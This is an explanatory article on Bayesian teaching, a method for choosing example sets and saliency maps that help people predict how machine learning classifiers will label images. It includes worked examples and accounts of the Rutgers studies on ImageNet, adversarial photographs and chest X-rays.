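# Bayesian teaching as a way to explain machine learning models to people

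## What is Bayesian teaching, and what does it mean to explain a model with it?

Bayesian teaching is a mathematical method for choosing examples that will lead a learner to a particular conclusion. It starts from a model of how the learner reasons. For each set of examples that a teacher could show, that model gives the belief the learner would end up with, and the method favours the sets that leave the learner most confident of the intended conclusion. Cognitive scientists devised it in the 2000s to describe how people teach one another. From 2017 a group at Rutgers University in New Jersey applied it to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine learning systems understandable to the people who use them. (The phrase "Bayesian teaching" also names a way of training language models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner, which is a different thing.)

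Bayesian teaching addresses a problem that arises whenever people rely on a system whose inner workings they cannot follow. For example, a modern image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of several categories. It does this using millions of numerical parameters, and a user learns nothing useful by reading them. The user still needs to predict what the classifier will do with the next image, and especially when it will be wrong. Past cases can help, but a person has time for only a few of them. Someone has to choose them carefully, because some cases reveal a lot about the classifier and others reveal almost nothing.

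Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, gave people this task. In one trial a participant saw a photograph of a barn and had to say whether a classifier had labelled it "Barn" or "Flagpole". Next to it were four images from the classifier's training data, two of barns and two of flagpoles, which Bayesian teaching had selected. The classifier's label was "Flagpole". Participants who trusted their own eyes would have answered "Barn", and would have been right about the photograph and wrong about the classifier. (Assuming that an AI will judge a case as one would oneself is known as belief projection.)

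The target model is the AI system being explained, which in this trial is the classifier. The target inference is what the person should come to believe about it, here that it labelled this photograph "Flagpole". The teaching set is the small group of examples shown to the person as the explanation. The learner model is a computable stand-in for the person. It takes in a teaching set and returns the probability that a learner would reach the target inference. Fidelity is how often a person's predictions of the target model's output match its actual output. It differs from accuracy because someone who predicts the correct label for every photograph will still have low fidelity if the classifier is often wrong.

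### The rule

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the method as a single equation:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

On the left, P_T(x | Θ) is the probability that the teacher (T) shows x, where Θ (theta) is the target inference and x is a candidate explanation, which in most work on explaining models is a teaching set. P_L(Θ | x) is the learner model, the probability that the learner (L) would give to Θ after seeing x. P(x) is a weight that the designer gives x before considering what it teaches. It can favour small sets over large ones, or examples that are easy to prepare. If the designer has no such preference, P(x) is the same for every x and cancels. The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate x′ in a pool that the designer also fixes, such as all sets of four images,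 and serves only to make the probabilities add up to one.

Bayesian teaching chooses a teaching set with probability proportional to how confident the modelled learner would be in the intended conclusion after seeing it. If one set would leave the learner twice as confident as another, the method picks it twice as often, other things being equal.

The learner's confidence comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaled values are the posterior probabilities, and P_L(Θ | x) is the one for the target inference.

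The equation gives a probability for every candidate set. A designer could always choose the most probable set, which is simpler because it needs only the numerator. But Yang, Folke and Shafto warn that if the learner model is somewhat wrong about people, the top-ranked set may be a poor one, and the system will show it every time. In that situation, drawing sets at random in proportion to their probabilities can do better on average. It also lets researchers test the predictions by showing people sets of varying predicted quality.

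### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts coloured shapes and flags the red ones. The learner does not know this and considers three rules equally likely: the classifier flags red items, round items, or only items that are both red and round. The teacher may show the learner one item, chosen from four kinds, together with the classifier's output.

| Item and output | Rules that still fit | Learner's belief in "flags red" | Teaching probability |
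|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, flagged | red | 1 | 6/13 |
| Blue round, not flagged | red; red and round | 1/2 | 3/13 |
| Red round, flagged | all three | 1/3 | 2/13 |
| Blue square, not flagged | all three | 1/3 | 2/13 |

The flagged red square leaves only one possible rule, because the other two would not have flagged it. The unflagged blue round item rules out "round", so two rules remain. The other two items fit all three rules, so the learner is as uncertain as before. The four beliefs add up to 13/6, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The red square is the most likely choice, at about 46%.

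All four items accurately reflect the classifier's behaviour, but a flagged red round item teaches nothing here because the rival rules predict it equally well, even though it may look like the natural example to show. In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) show this by rearranging the equation so that the teaching probability is proportional to the example's probability under the target hypothesis, divided by its average probability under all the hypotheses the learner considers. An example that is typical of the target but just as typical of its rivals therefore scores low.

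The best explanation also depends on the learner. If the learner had never considered the rule "red and round", the unflagged blue round item would be as decisive as the red square, and each would have a teaching probability of 1/3, even though the classifier is the same. This is why so much of the evidence on Bayesian teaching depends on whether the learner model resembles real people.

### Origins in the psychology of teaching

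Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2008 to describe how people teach with examples. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) developed it and tested it in three experiments. In the model, the teacher chooses examples according to what the learner would infer from them, and the learner takes into account that a teacher chose them.

The coloured shapes illustrate the second half. Suppose the learner sees the unflagged blue round item. A learner who treats it as a random observation gives "red" and "red and round" a credence of 1/2 each. A learner who knows that a teacher picked it also considers how likely each teacher was to do so. A teacher of "red" would have shown this item with probability 3/13, since the red square was available and better. A teacher of "red and round" has no decisive item to show, and would have shown this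 one with probability 3/10. This learner therefore gives "red and round" about 57% and "red" about 43%. A teacher who foresees this will choose a little differently, the learner can foresee that in turn, and so on. Shafto and colleagues define rational teaching as the point at which these adjustments stop. Here, the probability that a teacher of "red" shows the red square settles at exactly 1/2, compared with 6/13 after a single pass.

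In the first experiment, eighteen students played a game in which they saw a rectangle on a board and marked points to help an imagined learner guess where it was. The computer labelled each point as inside or outside the rectangle. The model predicts that helpful points inside will lie in the corners and helpful points outside will lie just beyond the edge. The students' choices closely matched this prediction. After correction for area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners and 97% of their outside points fell in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle, whereas random selection would have scattered the points.

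Other students then guessed rectangles from labelled points. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle drew rectangles with those points near the corners. A comparison group, who had picked the points themselves, did not. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief, because the groups also differed in who had actually chosen the points.

The second experiment separated how examples were chosen from how people believed they were chosen. It used 27 cards, each showing a line, and most of the lines were of medium length. Of 28 people asked to pick three cards to teach someone the spread of lengths, nearly half took one short, one medium and one long, whereas random draws would mostly have produced three medium ones. The researchers then showed three cards to each of 84 other people. Some saw sets that a teacher had picked and others saw random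 sets. Within each group, half were told that a teacher had picked the cards and half were told that the draw was random. People who were told that a teacher had picked the cards accepted a smaller range of new lines as belonging to the category, however the cards had actually been selected.

The evidence that people use the full back-and-forth reasoning is less consistent for learners than for teachers. In the third experiment, students taught or inferred which of three variables caused which, using two demonstrations of what happened when someone switched a variable on. The teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. Learners who had first played the teacher showed all four predicted effects. Learners who had not taught first showed only two of the four, and two of three in the rectangle game. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the full reasoning is demanding,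 and that people who have just taught can instead remember which examples go with which concept.

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) works through an example that shows how much it matters whether learners know they are being taught. A learner must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, below which items are white and above which they are black. The learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of items if they are drawn at random. A learner who chooses which items to ask about can halve the remaining interval with each question. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two items, one just below it and one just above, even if the learner assumes they were drawn at random. A learner who expects to be taught could manage with one item, placed exactly on the cut-off, by guessing why the teacher put it there. Computer scientists call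 this last arrangement collusion, and Zhu's framework excludes it.

The work on explaining AI makes the same exclusion. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang and Shafto (2017) describe their method as a one-step approximation of the recursive theory. The teacher reasons about the learner, but the modelled learner treats the examples as ordinary evidence and infers nothing from the fact that someone selected them. This saves a great deal of computation, but a person who receives four images as an explanation knows that they are not a random sample, and the card experiment suggests that such knowledge narrows people's inferences. Ignoring this knowledge is one possible source of learner mismatch, the gap between what the learner model infers from examples and what people infer.

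### From teaching people to explaining machines

Bayesian teaching began to move from classrooms to computers when Eaves and Shafto observed that machines were accumulating knowledge faster than experts could interpret it, while people still made most of the decisions. Computers can exchange what they have learned as bits, but people have to learn it from data. Eaves and Shafto therefore proposed that a machine should teach people what it has found as a good teacher would, by picking a few informative examples from its data.

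They tried this on topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. Their model had found 16 topics in the synopses of 1,000 films from the Internet Movie Database. The teaching rule selected *Apocalypse Now* as the best synopsis for teaching the topic that roughly corresponded to war. The two synopses with the highest plain likelihood were for dramas unrelated to war. In a separate simulation, a computer learner recovered the true topics with less error from documents chosen by the teaching rule than from random ones. In a model with three topics, this advantage was largest with few documents and had mostly disappeared by the fourth. No human learner took part in these tests, so they show that the rule works for a learner whose reasoning matches the rule's assumptions.

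Yang and Shafto proposed Bayesian teaching as a general approach to explainable AI. They argued that every machine learning model learns from data and that users can also understand data, so the examples most relevant to a model's conclusions can serve as a common language between the two. The approach applies to any model that can be described in terms of Bayesian inference, and they surveyed the main branches of machine learning to show how many qualify. As evidence with people, they cited an earlier online study in which a program had sorted images into its own categories. Participants who saw examples chosen by Bayesian teaching predicted those categories better than participants who saw, for instance, the images with the highest likelihood. Yang and Shafto acknowledged that examples cover only part of what philosophers and psychologists mean by explanation.

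A schoolteacher's target inference is a fact about the world, but when Bayesian teaching is used to explain a model, the target inference is a fact about that model, including its mistakes. In the barn trial, a good teaching set leads the participant to answer "Flagpole", even though the picture's subject is not a flagpole. Yang, Folke and Shafto connect this goal with auditing, where the user already knows the right answers and wants to learn where the system departs from them. The goal fits less well where the AI is more likely than its user to be right, as it may be when it assists with a difficult diagnosis. In such cases, they argue, the explanation should also lead the user towards the right answer, so the target inference has to include that answer.

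The target inference can also be broad or narrow. In the 2017 proposal, Θ could be an entire model or part of it, such as the categories it had formed. In the barn study, Θ was one label for one photograph. The narrower target makes the learner model's task easier to state, but it doesn't reduce the size of the search. Yang and Shafto had already listed that size among their main technical obstacles. A pool of 1,000 images contains about 41 billion different sets of four, and the full rule requires the learner model's output for every set.

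## How are the examples chosen for a real model?

In practice, researchers replace the full rule with a search. They draw a limited number of candidate teaching sets, score each with a learner model, and choose among those with suitable scores. The barn photograph from the study by Yang and colleagues can illustrate the steps.

1. The researchers run the target model on the photograph, and it outputs "Flagpole". They also pick a rival label for the two-choice prediction task. When the target model is wrong, as it is here, the rival is the true category, "Barn". When it is right, the rival is a category that the model tends to confuse with the correct one.
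2. They draw candidate teaching sets from the training data. Each set contains two flagpole images and two barn images.
3. They fit the learner model to one candidate set.
4. They run the fitted learner model on the photograph. The probability that it gives to "Flagpole" is that set's simulated fidelity.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other candidates and select a set according to its score.

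The score depends on the photograph, the label and the four examples together. Images that explain one of the classifier's decisions well may be useless for another, so the search starts again for every photograph.

The same group used these steps in two other studies. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) used unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently mislabels but people find easy. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used a system that checks X-rays for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

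### Too many sets to score

The categories in the ImageNet study have roughly 1,000 training images each, so there are about 500,000 ways to pick two images from one category. Each set of examples combines one pair from each of two categories, which makes about 2.5 × 10^11 possible sets for a single photograph. A computer that scored a million sets per second would take almost three days to score them all, and more than two years to do so for the 300 trials the researchers prepared.

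Yang and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random pairs from each category and combined every pair from one with every pair from the other, which gave a million sets. They wanted both good and poor sets for their test with people, and a million candidates usually covered the range of scores from 0 to 1. The other two studies needed only good sets and scored far fewer.

| Material | Sets scored per image | How the researchers chose |
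|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (Yang and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | Any set above 0.8 for the "helpful" condition; scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the comparison condition |
| Adversarial photographs (Folke and colleagues) | Up to 200 | The first set above 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays (Folke and colleagues) | 10,000 | A random pick among sets that left the learner model within one in a million of certainty |

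A small sample is enough if good sets are common. If 1% of all sets scored above 0.8, a search through 200 random sets would miss them all about 13% of the time. With 2%, it would miss them all less than 2% of the time. In the adversarial study, the search failed for one of the 90 target images, and the researchers dropped that trial. Sets above the threshold were therefore probably not rare for most images.

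Yang and colleagues also name more efficient methods for larger problems. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates found so far, could look for a set with a particular score. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step from one candidate to another, could draw sets in proportion to their scores. They expect both methods to help most when a designer wants to show more than a few examples of each category.

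The number of sets a study can practically score depends mainly on the learner model. In their general paper on abstraction and validation, Yang and colleagues treat the learner model as one of four separable parts of any explanation method, along with the inference to be explained, the medium of explanation and the model of the explainer. They argue that developers can recombine parts from different systems. The Rutgers studies did this by keeping the selection steps much the same and building a new learner model for each task.

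### The PLDA learner

The classifier in the ImageNet study is ResNet-50, a neural network with fifty layers. The layers before the last turn an image into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar images. The last layer converts this list into a score for each category. Its weights are fixed, so the network can't use four new examples to revise its answer. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the last layer with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which models each category as a bell-shaped cloud of feature vectors.

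In this model, all the clouds have the same shape and differ only in where their centres lie. Training on labelled images determines Ψ (psi), which is how widely the centres are scattered compared with the spread of images around each centre. The model also shifts, rotates and rescales the feature vectors so that the centres scatter around zero and the images in each category have a variance of one around their own centre.

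Suppose the learner model receives two images from a category, with transformed features u₁ and u₂. The probability density that it gives to a new image u* from the same category is a normal distribution:

f(u* | u₁, u₂) = N( u* ; mean = Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) × (u₁ + u₂), variance = Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) + 1 )

The mean is the learner's estimate of the category's centre. It lies slightly closer to zero than the average of the two images, because two images are weak evidence and the learner shifts the estimate towards the middle of the feature space. The variance is the sum of 1, for the spread of images around their centre, and Ψ/(2Ψ + 1), for the learner's uncertainty about where the centre is. With real images, the formula applies to many dimensions at once.

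The learner model calculates this density for the pair from category A, which is the target model's label, and for the pair from category B, the rival. Simulated fidelity is A's share of the total:

simulated fidelity = f(u* | A pair) / [ f(u* | A pair) + f(u* | B pair) ]

A computer can evaluate these formulas directly, without training or simulation for each set. The score depends on only one number per pair, so calculating 2,000 densities, 1,000 for each category, is enough to score all million combinations.

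#### An example with one feature

Suppose each image has a single feature and Ψ = 4. The multiplier Ψ/(2Ψ + 1) is 4/9, and the variance is 13/9, or about 1.44. The target image lies at 0.5, and the target model has labelled it A. The two examples from category A lie at 1 and 2, so the learner places the centre of A at 4/9 × (1 + 2), or about 1.33. The density of A's cloud at 0.5 is 0.261. The table shows the effect of changing only the examples from category B.

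| Category B examples | Estimated centre of B | Density of B at 0.5 | Simulated fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −2 | −2.22 | 0.026 | 0.91 |
| −2 and −1 | −1.33 | 0.104 | 0.72 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.44 | 0.332 | 0.44 |

With the B examples at −3 and −2, the learner model assigns 91% probability to the target model's answer. With the B examples at 0 and 1, it gives the opposite answer, although the target image and the A examples are the same. The learner has to choose between two labels, so its answer depends on whether the image fits A better than B, not on how well it fits A in absolute terms. The image is not especially close to A's centre in any of the three cases. A is still clearly the better fit when B's centre is far away, but when B's centre is at 0.44, that centre almost coincides with the image.

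When a classifier has labeled a photograph of a barn as a flagpole, the barn examples matter as much as the flagpole examples in explaining why. The score rises when the flagpole images resemble the photograph and when the barn images look nothing like it.

Under the formula, an unrestricted search for the highest score would pair the A images whose estimated centre is nearest the target with the B images whose estimated centre is farthest from it. Moving the B examples out to −6 and −5 raises the simulated fidelity above 0.9999, but images that extreme are a poor guide to what category B normally looks like.

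The examples affect the score only through their sum. A pair of category A images at −2 and 5 gives the same result as a pair at 1 and 2, because the learner assumes that every category has the same spread and so learns nothing from how varied the examples are. It also learns nothing from category names. It estimates where barns lie only from the two barn images in the set, and it would return the same probability if the labels were "Category A" and "Category B".

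Replacing the last layer reduced accuracy. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the PLDA version of ResNet-50 ranked the correct label first for 52.9% of images. The probabilistic version that Folke and colleagues built for the adversarial study reached 75.9%, close to the original network's accuracy. Yang and colleagues used the PLDA version, retrained on 100 categories, as both the target model and the learner model, so their participants had to predict the classifications of a modified ResNet-50. The two models shared all their parameters, but the target model drew on about 100,000 training images and chose among 100 labels, whereas the learner model was given four images and chose between two labels.

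### A learner that starts with the classifier's weights

For the adversarial photographs, Folke and colleagues left the target model as an ordinary ResNet-50 and made only the learner model probabilistic. They kept the network's feature vectors and turned the last layer into a Bayesian logistic regression with two categories. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The Bayesian version has a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. Four example images shift that distribution, and the learner's answer for the target image is an average over it:

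P(label | image, examples) = ∫ P(label | image, W) p(W | examples) dW

Here W stands for the weights. The integral has no simple solution, so the calculation uses three approximations.

The researchers first needed a prior, which describes the learner before it sees any examples. They used a normal distribution centred on the weights from a ResNet-50 classification layer trained on ImageNet. Its spread should reflect how precisely the ImageNet data determine each weight. By their count, the last layer has 1,024 features for each of 1,000 categories, so describing the spread exactly would take a matrix with about a million rows and a million columns, too large to compute or store. They approximated it by combining two smaller matrices, one for the features and one for the categories, with about two million entries in total. This Kronecker-factored approximation assumes that the features vary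 independently of the category scores.

The learner model then needs a posterior, the distribution of the weights after it sees four images. Folke and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable weights, measures how sharply the probability falls away around them, and substitutes a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. For example, suppose there is one weight, its prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the learner sees one positive example whose feature equals 1. The most probable weight moves from 0 to 0.40. The curvature there is 1.24, so the approximate posterior has a variance of 1/1.24, or 0.81, slightly less than the prior's.

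In the last step, the researchers drew 100 sets of weights from the posterior and averaged their predictions. Unlike a prediction from the most probable weights alone, the average reflects the uncertainty that remains after four images.

Each candidate set therefore takes a lot of computation. For each one, the researchers reset the prior, trained the learner for 128 passes over the four images (using randomly altered copies), estimated the curvature and sampled the weights. The PLDA learner needs only a formula, and the two categories in a set can be scored separately. The logistic learner has to be refitted for each combination of four images, which helps to explain why this search covered at most 200 sets and stopped at the first one above 0.8.

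The logistic learner also has a different starting point from the PLDA learner. It begins with weights for the two categories in question, taken from a network trained on the same data as the target model. The target model's weights favour the label it chose, so this learner will usually lean towards that label before it sees any examples. Part of a score of 0.8 may therefore come from the prior and not from the four images. A person looking at an adversarial photograph would usually lean towards the true category instead.

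### Four parameters for X-rays

In the X-ray study, the target model is built on a neural network called AlbuNet. AlbuNet gives every pixel of an X-ray a probability that it lies in a region of pneumothorax. The original system then applied two cut-offs, and diagnosed pneumothorax if more than b₂ pixels had a probability above b₁. Hard cut-offs can only produce a yes or a no, so Folke and colleagues replaced them with logistic curves, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Their version was correct for 90% of images, compared with 86% for the original rule. It gives each pixel j a score:

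p_j = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x_j1 − b₁)) × 1/(1 + e^−(w₂x_j2 − b₂))

x_j1 is AlbuNet's probability for the pixel. x_j2 lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the X-ray contains many pixels with a probability above 0.05 and when this pixel ranks high among them. The probability of pneumothorax for the whole X-ray is the largest p_j. The printed formula multiplies the pixels' scores together, but Folke and colleagues explain it as picking out the maximum. An X-ray with many high-probability pixels therefore receives a high probability of pneumothorax.

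Each curve has a weight w, which controls how steep it is, and crosses one half where the input equals b/w. With w₁ = 20 and b₁ = 10, for example, the midpoint is at 0.5. A pixel probability of 0.4 then gives 0.12 and 0.6 gives 0.88, instead of the 0 and 1 that a hard cut-off would give.

The target model's four parameters, w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂, come from fitting this formula to the entire training set. The learner model uses the same formula but fits the parameters to only four X-rays. Every candidate set of four contains one X-ray on which the AI correctly found pneumothorax, one on which it correctly found none, one false alarm and one missed case. The X-rays carry the AI's labels, so the learner model fits the AI's mistakes as well as its successes.

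The researchers then kept the sets that brought the learner model within one in a million of certainty about the AI's answer. Four X-rays can produce this much confidence probably because the learner has no prior to limit it. If some combination of cut-offs separates the AI's positive cases from its negative ones, fitting the model makes the curves steeper and steeper, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. Folke and colleagues describe their choice as the most probable teaching set, but their procedure picks at random among all the sets that pass the threshold. The scores of those sets are so close that ranking them would mean little.

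In all three image studies, the learner model starts from feature vectors or pixel probabilities produced by a network that the target model also uses. It learns only the final decision from the examples, so unlike a person looking at the same examples, it never has to work out which parts of an image matter.

### When even one set is too expensive

For the topic models that Eaves and Shafto studied, it is hard to score even one document, before any search begins. The learner sees only the words in a document, not which topic each word came from. To judge how strongly the document supports the target topics, it has to sum over every possible assignment of words to topics. With T topics and N words, there are T^N assignments. Three topics and ten words give 3^10 = 59,049, which a computer can sum over exactly. Twenty topics and sixty words give about 10^78.

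Eaves and Shafto estimated the sum with importance sampling. This method draws assignments at random, divides each one's contribution to the sum by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results, which are called weights. The estimate is good if the draws include the assignments that contribute a lot. If every assignment is equally likely to be drawn, most draws contribute almost nothing, and a few enormous weights dominate the average. Sequential importance sampling avoids much of this problem by assigning the words one at a time and choosing each word's topic according to how well it fits the words already assigned.

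Sequential and uniform sampling can be compared by their effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones. For M draws, it equals M / (1 + the variance of the weights). Eaves and Shafto tested both methods on 512 small cases with known exact answers, using 1,000 draws each time. The average effective sample size was 891 for sequential sampling and 239 for uniform sampling.

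The sequential method also made larger problems feasible. About 1,000 draws reduced the relative error to 5% for the sixty-word document with twenty topics. The number needed grew in proportion to the number of words, and was higher for models in which each document concentrates on a few topics and each topic on a few words. The draws are independent, so many processors can share the work.

For some of their simulations, Eaves and Shafto generated new teaching documents with an algorithm called Metropolis–Hastings. It starts with a document, changes a few words at random and compares the scores of the old and new versions. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, provided that a change and its reverse are equally likely to be tried. Over many steps, documents appear in proportion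 to their teaching probabilities.

The same procedure would work for sets of images. In the one-feature example, a move from the set that scores 0.72 to the one that scores 0.91 would always go ahead, and a move to the one that scores 0.44 would go ahead with a probability of 0.44/0.72, or about 61%. The procedure uses only the ratio of the two scores, so it doesn't require the sum over all possible sets.

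The standard algorithm assumes exact scores, but Eaves and Shafto had only estimates. They used a variant called pseudo-marginal sampling, which still draws from the correct distribution if the estimates are, on average, right or off by a constant factor.

The film synopses needed no such chain, because there were only 1,000 candidates. Eaves and Shafto scored every synopsis sixteen times, with 100,000 draws each time. They also found that the cosine distance between a synopsis and the target topics, a simple comparison of their word proportions, had a correlation of −0.93 with the teaching probability for the war topic and −0.69 for all 16 topics together. This distance takes less computation, so with a larger pool a designer could calculate it for every document and run the full calculation only for the nearest ones.

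### The best set or a proportional draw

The image studies used the score as a filter, and none drew sets in proportion to their teaching probabilities. One reason may be that proportional drawing is quite a weak form of selection. Suppose the three sets in the one-feature example were the only candidates. Their scores of 0.91, 0.72 and 0.44 add up to 2.07, so proportional drawing would show them 44%, 35% and 21% of the time. About one person in five would receive the set that leads the learner model to the wrong answer.

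A large pool doesn't solve this problem, because the score cannot go above 1. A perfect set is only twice as likely to be drawn as any one set that scores 0.5 and leaves the learner undecided, and there may be far more sets of the second kind. If the scores in a pool were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a proportional draw would produce a set below 0.5 a quarter of the time and a set above 0.8 only 36% of the time.

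Choosing the highest-scoring set avoids weak sets, but a search through billions of sets will tend to find ones that exploit the learner model's peculiarities, such as the PLDA learner's preference for extreme examples of the rival category. Filtering only by a threshold of 0.8 is a compromise. It removes sets that are unhelpful to the learner model and leaves some ordinary variety among the rest, but it treats a set scoring 0.81 the same as one scoring 0.99.

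Example sets with a simulated fidelity below 0.2 should push a learner towards the wrong label. Yang and colleagues took misleading examples from these sets for a separate test of which examples people preferred.

### Adding a cost for effort

The rule as the image studies used it contains no reason to prefer a small teaching set to a large one. The researchers simply fixed the size at four. Zhu makes the trade-off explicit by asking the teacher to find the set D that minimises

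−log p(θ* | D) + effort(D)

where θ* is what the teacher wants the learner to believe. The first term is zero if the learner is certain of θ* and grows as the learner's belief in it falls. The second is whatever cost the designer attaches to preparing, showing and absorbing the examples. Zhu calls the total the Teaching Impedance of the set.

Zhu's optimal set is the most probable set under the Bayesian teaching rule if P(x) is proportional to e^(−effort). The negative logarithm of the rule's numerator, P_L(Θ | x) P(x), is −log P_L(Θ | x) − log P(x), which then matches Zhu's expression up to a constant. Fixing the size at four is equivalent to assigning zero effort to sets of four and infinite effort to sets of any other size.

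The penalty on teaching effort makes a large difference in one of Zhu's demonstrations. The teacher wants the learner to believe that three outcomes have probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The learner starts out biased the other way, roughly as if it had already seen the outcomes six, three and one times. With no penalty, the best strategy is to overwhelm this bias with examples, and Zhu's program chose 3,215 before it reached its computing limit. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, it chose ten: none of the first outcome, two of the second and eight of the third. A set of one, three and six would have matched the true proportions, but its Teaching Impedance was 4.51, compared with 2.65 for the chosen set. The chosen set works better because it exaggerates the true proportions, which counteracts the learner's bias.

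The PLDA learner calls for the same kind of exaggeration. In the one-feature example, the learner pulls its estimate towards zero, so the pair of category A images that best fits the target image averages 0.5625, which puts the estimated centre at 0.5. Zhu's formula for teaching the mean of a normal distribution gives the same figure if the learner's prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.

For such a learner, the best number of examples is 1/(2c) − σ²/σ₀², where c is the cost of each example, σ² is the variance of the examples and σ₀² is the variance of the learner's prior. With σ² = 1 and σ₀² = 4, a cost of 0.2 per example gives 2.25, which rounds to two. At a cost of 2, the formula gives zero, so the best choice is not to teach. Zhu notes that not teaching is also best when the learner's prior is so narrow that a few examples would hardly change it.

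Zhu's method works for a family of models in which the learner needs only a few totals from the data, such as the sum of the examples and the sum of their squares. It first calculates the best totals and then looks for examples that produce them. For instance, if the best set has three numbers that add up to 3 and whose squares add up to 5, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 produce those totals. This shortcut requires that the teacher be free to invent examples. Someone explaining an image classifier has to choose from existing photographs, so the Rutgers studies search a pool of examples.

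Zhu's teacher also knows exactly what the learner believes at the start and how it will respond to any set of examples. Zhu calls this a strong assumption and suggests that future teachers could estimate the learner's state by testing it.

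## Is a heat map also a form of teaching?

The teaching rule can also choose among the parts of a single image. In the barn study, Yang and colleagues treated pixels as very small examples and looked for the ones that would lead to the classifier's label. This produced a saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels that mattered to the classifier's output. In some versions of the barn trial, participants saw saliency maps for the photograph and each of the four examples. The photograph's map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the house, a hint that the classifier might not have answered "Barn".

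### Scoring random masks

A mask is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel. Multiplying an image by a mask leaves a pixel unchanged where the number is 1 and turns it black where the number is 0. The teaching rule gives each mask m a probability:

Q(m | y, d) = g(y | d, m) p(m) / ∫ g(y | d, m′) p(m′) dm′

Here d is the image and y is the label that the map should explain. g(y | d, m) is the probability that ResNet-50 gives to that label when it receives the masked image, and p(m) is the probability of the mask before any scoring. The integral runs over all possible masks and replaces the sum in the original rule.

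Yang and colleagues did not show people any single mask. They displayed the average mask, which they estimated from 1,000 random ones:

map ≈ Σ mᵢ g(y | d, mᵢ) / Σ g(y | d, mᵢ)

For each image, they ran ResNet-50 on all 1,000 masked versions and averaged the masks, weighting each mask by the label's probability. A trial with five images therefore took 5,000 runs of the network.

The masks came from a Gaussian process, which draws random surfaces in which nearby points have similar heights. The researchers set its length scale to 22.4 pixels, a tenth of the image's width. Heights at two points that far apart have a correlation of about 0.61, which falls close to zero at three times the distance. A logistic curve then turned each height into a number between 0 and 1, producing masks with irregular visible patches and soft edges.

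The heights had a mean of −100, so most pixels in a mask were dark. The published description gives a variance of 100, but it also puts most heights between −500 and 300, which fits a standard deviation of 100. A variance of 100 would make practically every mask black. If the standard deviation was 100, about 16% of pixels were visible on average, so a pixel that has no bearing on the label will have a map value of about 0.16. Only values above that are evidence for the label.

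Participants saw the maps either as a transparent colour overlay running from blue to red or as a blur applied to the image. The blur replaced each pixel with the average of a patch around it, which ranged from one pixel wide where the map was highest to 30 pixels wide where it was lowest.

### Why the average is better than the best mask

Yang and colleagues justify the average with an image of seven goldfish. A mask that reveals any one of the fish scores highly, so the best single mask may show only one. A person who saw that mask could reasonably conclude that the classifier had ignored the other six.

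As a smaller example of the arithmetic, suppose an image contains two goldfish and some water, and there are only three masks, each revealing one region.

| Region the mask reveals | Probability of "goldfish" | Value of that region in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Left fish | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Right fish | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Water | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The best mask shows the left fish and nothing else. The average marks both fish almost equally, and gives the water almost no weight.

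The average also loses information. Suppose one classifier gives the label only when both of two regions are visible, and another gives it when at least one is. If each region is visible in half of the masks, the average map gives both regions a value of 1 for the first classifier and 2/3 for the second, while the background is at 1/2 in both. If the colours run from each map's lowest value to its highest, the two maps look identical, even though the classifiers give different scores to some of the individual masks.

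### The same calculation under another name

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) had already published almost the same calculation, without referring to teaching. Their method, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), defines a pixel's importance as the average probability of the label over the masks that leave that pixel visible.

RISE therefore estimates how probable the label is when the pixel is visible, whereas the teaching version estimates how probable it is that the pixel was visible, given the label. For masks that are either fully on or fully off at each pixel, Bayes' rule connects the two:

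P(visible | label) = P(label | visible) × P(visible) / P(label)

P(label) is the same for every pixel in an image, and so is P(visible) if the random process favours no part of the image. The two maps then differ only by a constant factor and rank the pixels identically. In the goldfish example, RISE would give the three regions 0.90, 0.85 and 0.05, which are 1.8 times the values in the table. Yang and colleagues describe the two formulas as the same and say that the implementations differ only in how they sample masks. The divisors in the published formulas also differ, but this affects only the scale.

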